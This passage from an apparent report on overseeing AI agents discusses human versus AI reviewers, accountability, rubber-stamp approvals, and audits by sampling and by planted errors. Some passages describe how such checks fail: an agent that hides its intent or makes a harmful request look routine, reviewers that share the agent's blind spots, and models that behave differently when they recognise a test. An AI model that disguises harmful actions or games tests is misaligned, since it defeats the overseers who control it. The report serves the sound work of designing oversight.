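| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | It can help, but it doesn't count as human intervention |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Yes, except as a replacement for human approval at important checkpoints |
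| US guidance on model risk | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | Unsettled for agents; for other models, people provide the challenge |

These legal duties cover few of the actions in this report, so for most coding agents, the argument for a human reviewer has to be based on accountability or on the weaknesses of AI reviewers.

### What a person adds besides catching errors

An agent that screens job applicants may misread an unusual career path and reject a good candidate. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains its users to watch for this mistake, according to one of IMDA's case studies. A second AI might well catch more of these mistakes than a recruiter would. But its catch rate measures only how often it stops a wrong rejection, not what a candidate can do about one it misses.

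A person can have the standing to refuse. An AI reviewer can block an action only while someone leaves it switched on. Anthropic explains that a user can leave auto mode or run a command personally, even for actions that auto mode is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A head of security who refuses to approve a release is harder to get around, because overruling her takes someone more senior, who then becomes responsible for the release. A junior employee whose manager expects every request to be approved lacks that standing, even if the approval form has a "reject" button.

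A person can also have a duty to explain the decision. An AI reviewer can produce reasons on request, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted. People sometimes make up reasons afterwards too, but an employer, a court or a regulator can question them, check their answers against the records, and penalise them if they lied. DeBardeleben argued that agents have no career to lose, and the same applies to an AI reviewer.

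The rejected candidate also needs someone to appeal to. IMDA advises organisations to give users a human contact for complaints about an agent's decisions. The candidate may know something her application left out, for example that she was in military service during two apparent gaps in her career. An AI could read her explanation and might judge it well, but if the screening criteria are at fault, someone with authority over them has to change them and perhaps reopen other rejected applications.

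DeBardeleben distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a model will behave well, from accountability, which is about what happens when it doesn't. He compares trust in an AI to trust in a doctor, which is partly trust in the hospital, the profession and the law behind her. Similarly, a company's customers may accept an AI's decisions if they trust the people who will put its mistakes right.

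### What if the person isn't paying attention?

But many people approve requests without reading them, and an approval of this kind provides none of these benefits. A recruiter who accepts every ranking hasn't used her power to refuse. She can't explain a rejection beyond repeating the software's score, and if a candidate appeals, she will probably look at the same score again.

The objection is correct, and such approvals can even do harm. The candidate may be told that a person considered her application, and the recruiter may take the blame for a decision she never really made. A company shouldn't count a signature as accountability unless the person who signed had the time, information and skill to disagree, and could do so without being punished. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, similarly reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that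 oversight depends on the overseer's knowledge of AI, training and authority.

As agents take over more work, a company may still have people in charge of reviewing them but fewer who are able to do it. IMDA notes that people who have an agent write code for them may not be able to judge whether the code is robust. It also warns that when agents take over entry-level work, new staff lose the tasks they used to learn from.

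But a person can be accountable for an agent without approving its every action. A head of recruitment can answer for a screening agent by setting its criteria, checking its results, hearing appeals and switching it off if necessary. At the professional services firm PwC in Singapore, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use of a set of agents that draft reports, while other employees check the drafts before anyone relies on them, which leaves the owner with a job that one person can do attentively.

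### When the reviewer has the same faults as the agent

An AI reviewer may miss the errors that the agent makes, because models' mistakes are often correlated, even when the models come from different companies. The Federal Reserve sees a similar danger in the models its guidance covers. Several may rely on the same assumptions, data or methods and go wrong at the same time, so it advises banks to consider their models together as well as separately.

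The companies that sell AI reviewers acknowledge such limits. Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent, and Trębacz and colleagues say this risk also calls for other kinds of monitoring, such as reading the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Some of Auto-review's other limits come from the choice of model. When OpenAI described the system in April 2026, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 with low reasoning, presumably to save time and money, although more powerful models were better in the company's tests at recognising risks and working out what the user wanted.

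Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on), in the same announcement that reports auto mode catching far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The advice is consistent with that result because an engineer examining one important change to a system she knows is in a very different position from a tester answering a long series of prompts. Both companies benefit when customers trust their reviewers, so these warnings are more persuasive than the favourable test results.

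A person may also miss an agent's hidden motive. If the agent makes a harmful request look routine, someone who reads only that request will probably approve it too. A human reviewer is more useful if she has information the models lack, or can phone the colleague whose data the agent would delete.

Reviewers that aren't AI models can also avoid sharing the agent's faults. DeBardeleben proposes a form of separation of duties that he calls "engineered heterogeneity", which doesn't require every approver to be a person. A fixed spending limit or a test written by someone else will work even if the agent and an AI reviewer have the same blind spot. For a major change to a live system, it makes sense to use both a mechanical check and a human reviewer, because the check covers only the dangers somebody anticipated.

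Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, divides its internal IT requests roughly this way. It scores each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with the user's confirmation and an audit of a cross-section every two weeks |
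| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem, and an engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | People only |

The case study gives no error rates, so we can't tell how well this works, but it shows that a company can reserve the riskiest work for people without having them approve most of the rest. Password resets may not clearly belong in the lowest tier, though, since an attacker who obtains one could get in before anyone undoes it.

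### Where to spend human attention

In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a review. At five minutes each, a person would need 60 hours to review them all, but only 35 minutes to review the seven that Auto-review denied. The time saved is more useful if the person spends some of it checking the AI reviewer and deciding what it should enforce.

People can approve plans, which they already reject far more often than individual commands. IMDA suggests letting them edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking them to explain their decision in writing, which slows them down and leaves a record to examine later. A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, for example that a backup command will read a database without changing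 it. This helps people who can't read the command, but if the agent wrote the explanation, they are relying on the agent's own account of what the command does.

People can also write the policy that the AI reviewer applies. Auto-review takes a written security policy into account, and auto mode lets organisations add rules for actions that it must never approve, even when a user asks for them. A single rule, such as "never copy customer records to a repository that contractors can read", can affect thousands of decisions, even if it is badly worded. Before adopting a rule, a company can run it on last month's actions and have someone check what it would have blocked. People also have to supply facts that a model can't work out, such as which outside services the company trusts.

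### Sampling the reviewer's approvals

A person can check a random sample of the AI reviewer's approvals. If she checks 300 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all approvals are wrong (by the rule of three, 3/300). At five minutes each, the checks take 25 hours.

A limit of 1% may not be very reassuring, because if the reviewer approves 20,000 actions a month, up to about 200 of them could be wrong. If the person finds three errors in the 300, her best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

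A clean sample is also weak evidence of the reviewer's catch rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's actions is harmful and the reviewer approves everything, a sample of 300 approvals would still contain no harmful action 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), so a useless reviewer would usually pass this audit. If a reviewer caught 90% of the harmful actions, about 1 approval in 10,000 would be wrong. To confirm a rate that low, someone would have to check about 30,000 approvals without finding an error, which would take 2,500 hours.

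Sampling is more useful where errors are common or the stakes are high. A company might check 300 ordinary approvals a month but every approval of a payment over $10,000. The person should see the original request and the action's effects, not just the command. Mixing in some denied actions and hiding the AI's verdicts also helps, because she then has to form her own opinion. The denied actions can also reveal false alarms, which a sample of approvals can't contain.

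### Planting known errors

A company can measure the catch rate by deliberately giving the reviewer harmful actions. If it plants 100 and the reviewer stops 90, the true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This test is much more informative than a clean sample of 300 approvals, and checking the results takes almost no time because the company already knows the planted actions are harmful. OpenAI tests Auto-review partly on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few rare, dangerous situations.

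The same method works on human reviewers. As in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a company could occasionally show its staff a fake dangerous command, ideally after telling them that such tests happen. IMDA suggests signs of inattention that are easier to collect, such as rarely overruling the agent, responding very quickly, or making very different decisions from colleagues. These signs are ambiguous, but they may help a company decide which reviewers to test with planted errors.

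Planted errors test a reviewer only on dangers that somebody thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Checking random samples of real approvals can turn up problems nobody thought to plant, so the two methods work best together. Whoever adjusts the reviewer should not see the test cases in advance, or the reviewer may improve only on those cases.

### Hearing escalations

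People must also decide cases that the AI reviewer can't settle. OpenAI says Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, so each request can get much more attention. The person who answers should have authority over whatever is at risk. In the branch example, the user can say whether she meant the branches on the server, but she may have no right to give up a colleague's work. The colleague or the project's owner should decide that.

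If nobody is available to review an action, IMDA advises refusing it by default. This can hold up an agent overnight, so the company may need someone on call for urgent work, or safe work for the agent to do in the meantime.

An AI reviewer escalates only cases it is unsure about. If the agent mistakes a set of branches for abandoned ones and the reviewer makes the same mistake, the reviewer will approve the deletion without escalating it to a person. So even when a company receives few escalations, people still have to check a sample of approvals and plant errors to test whether the reviewer catches them.
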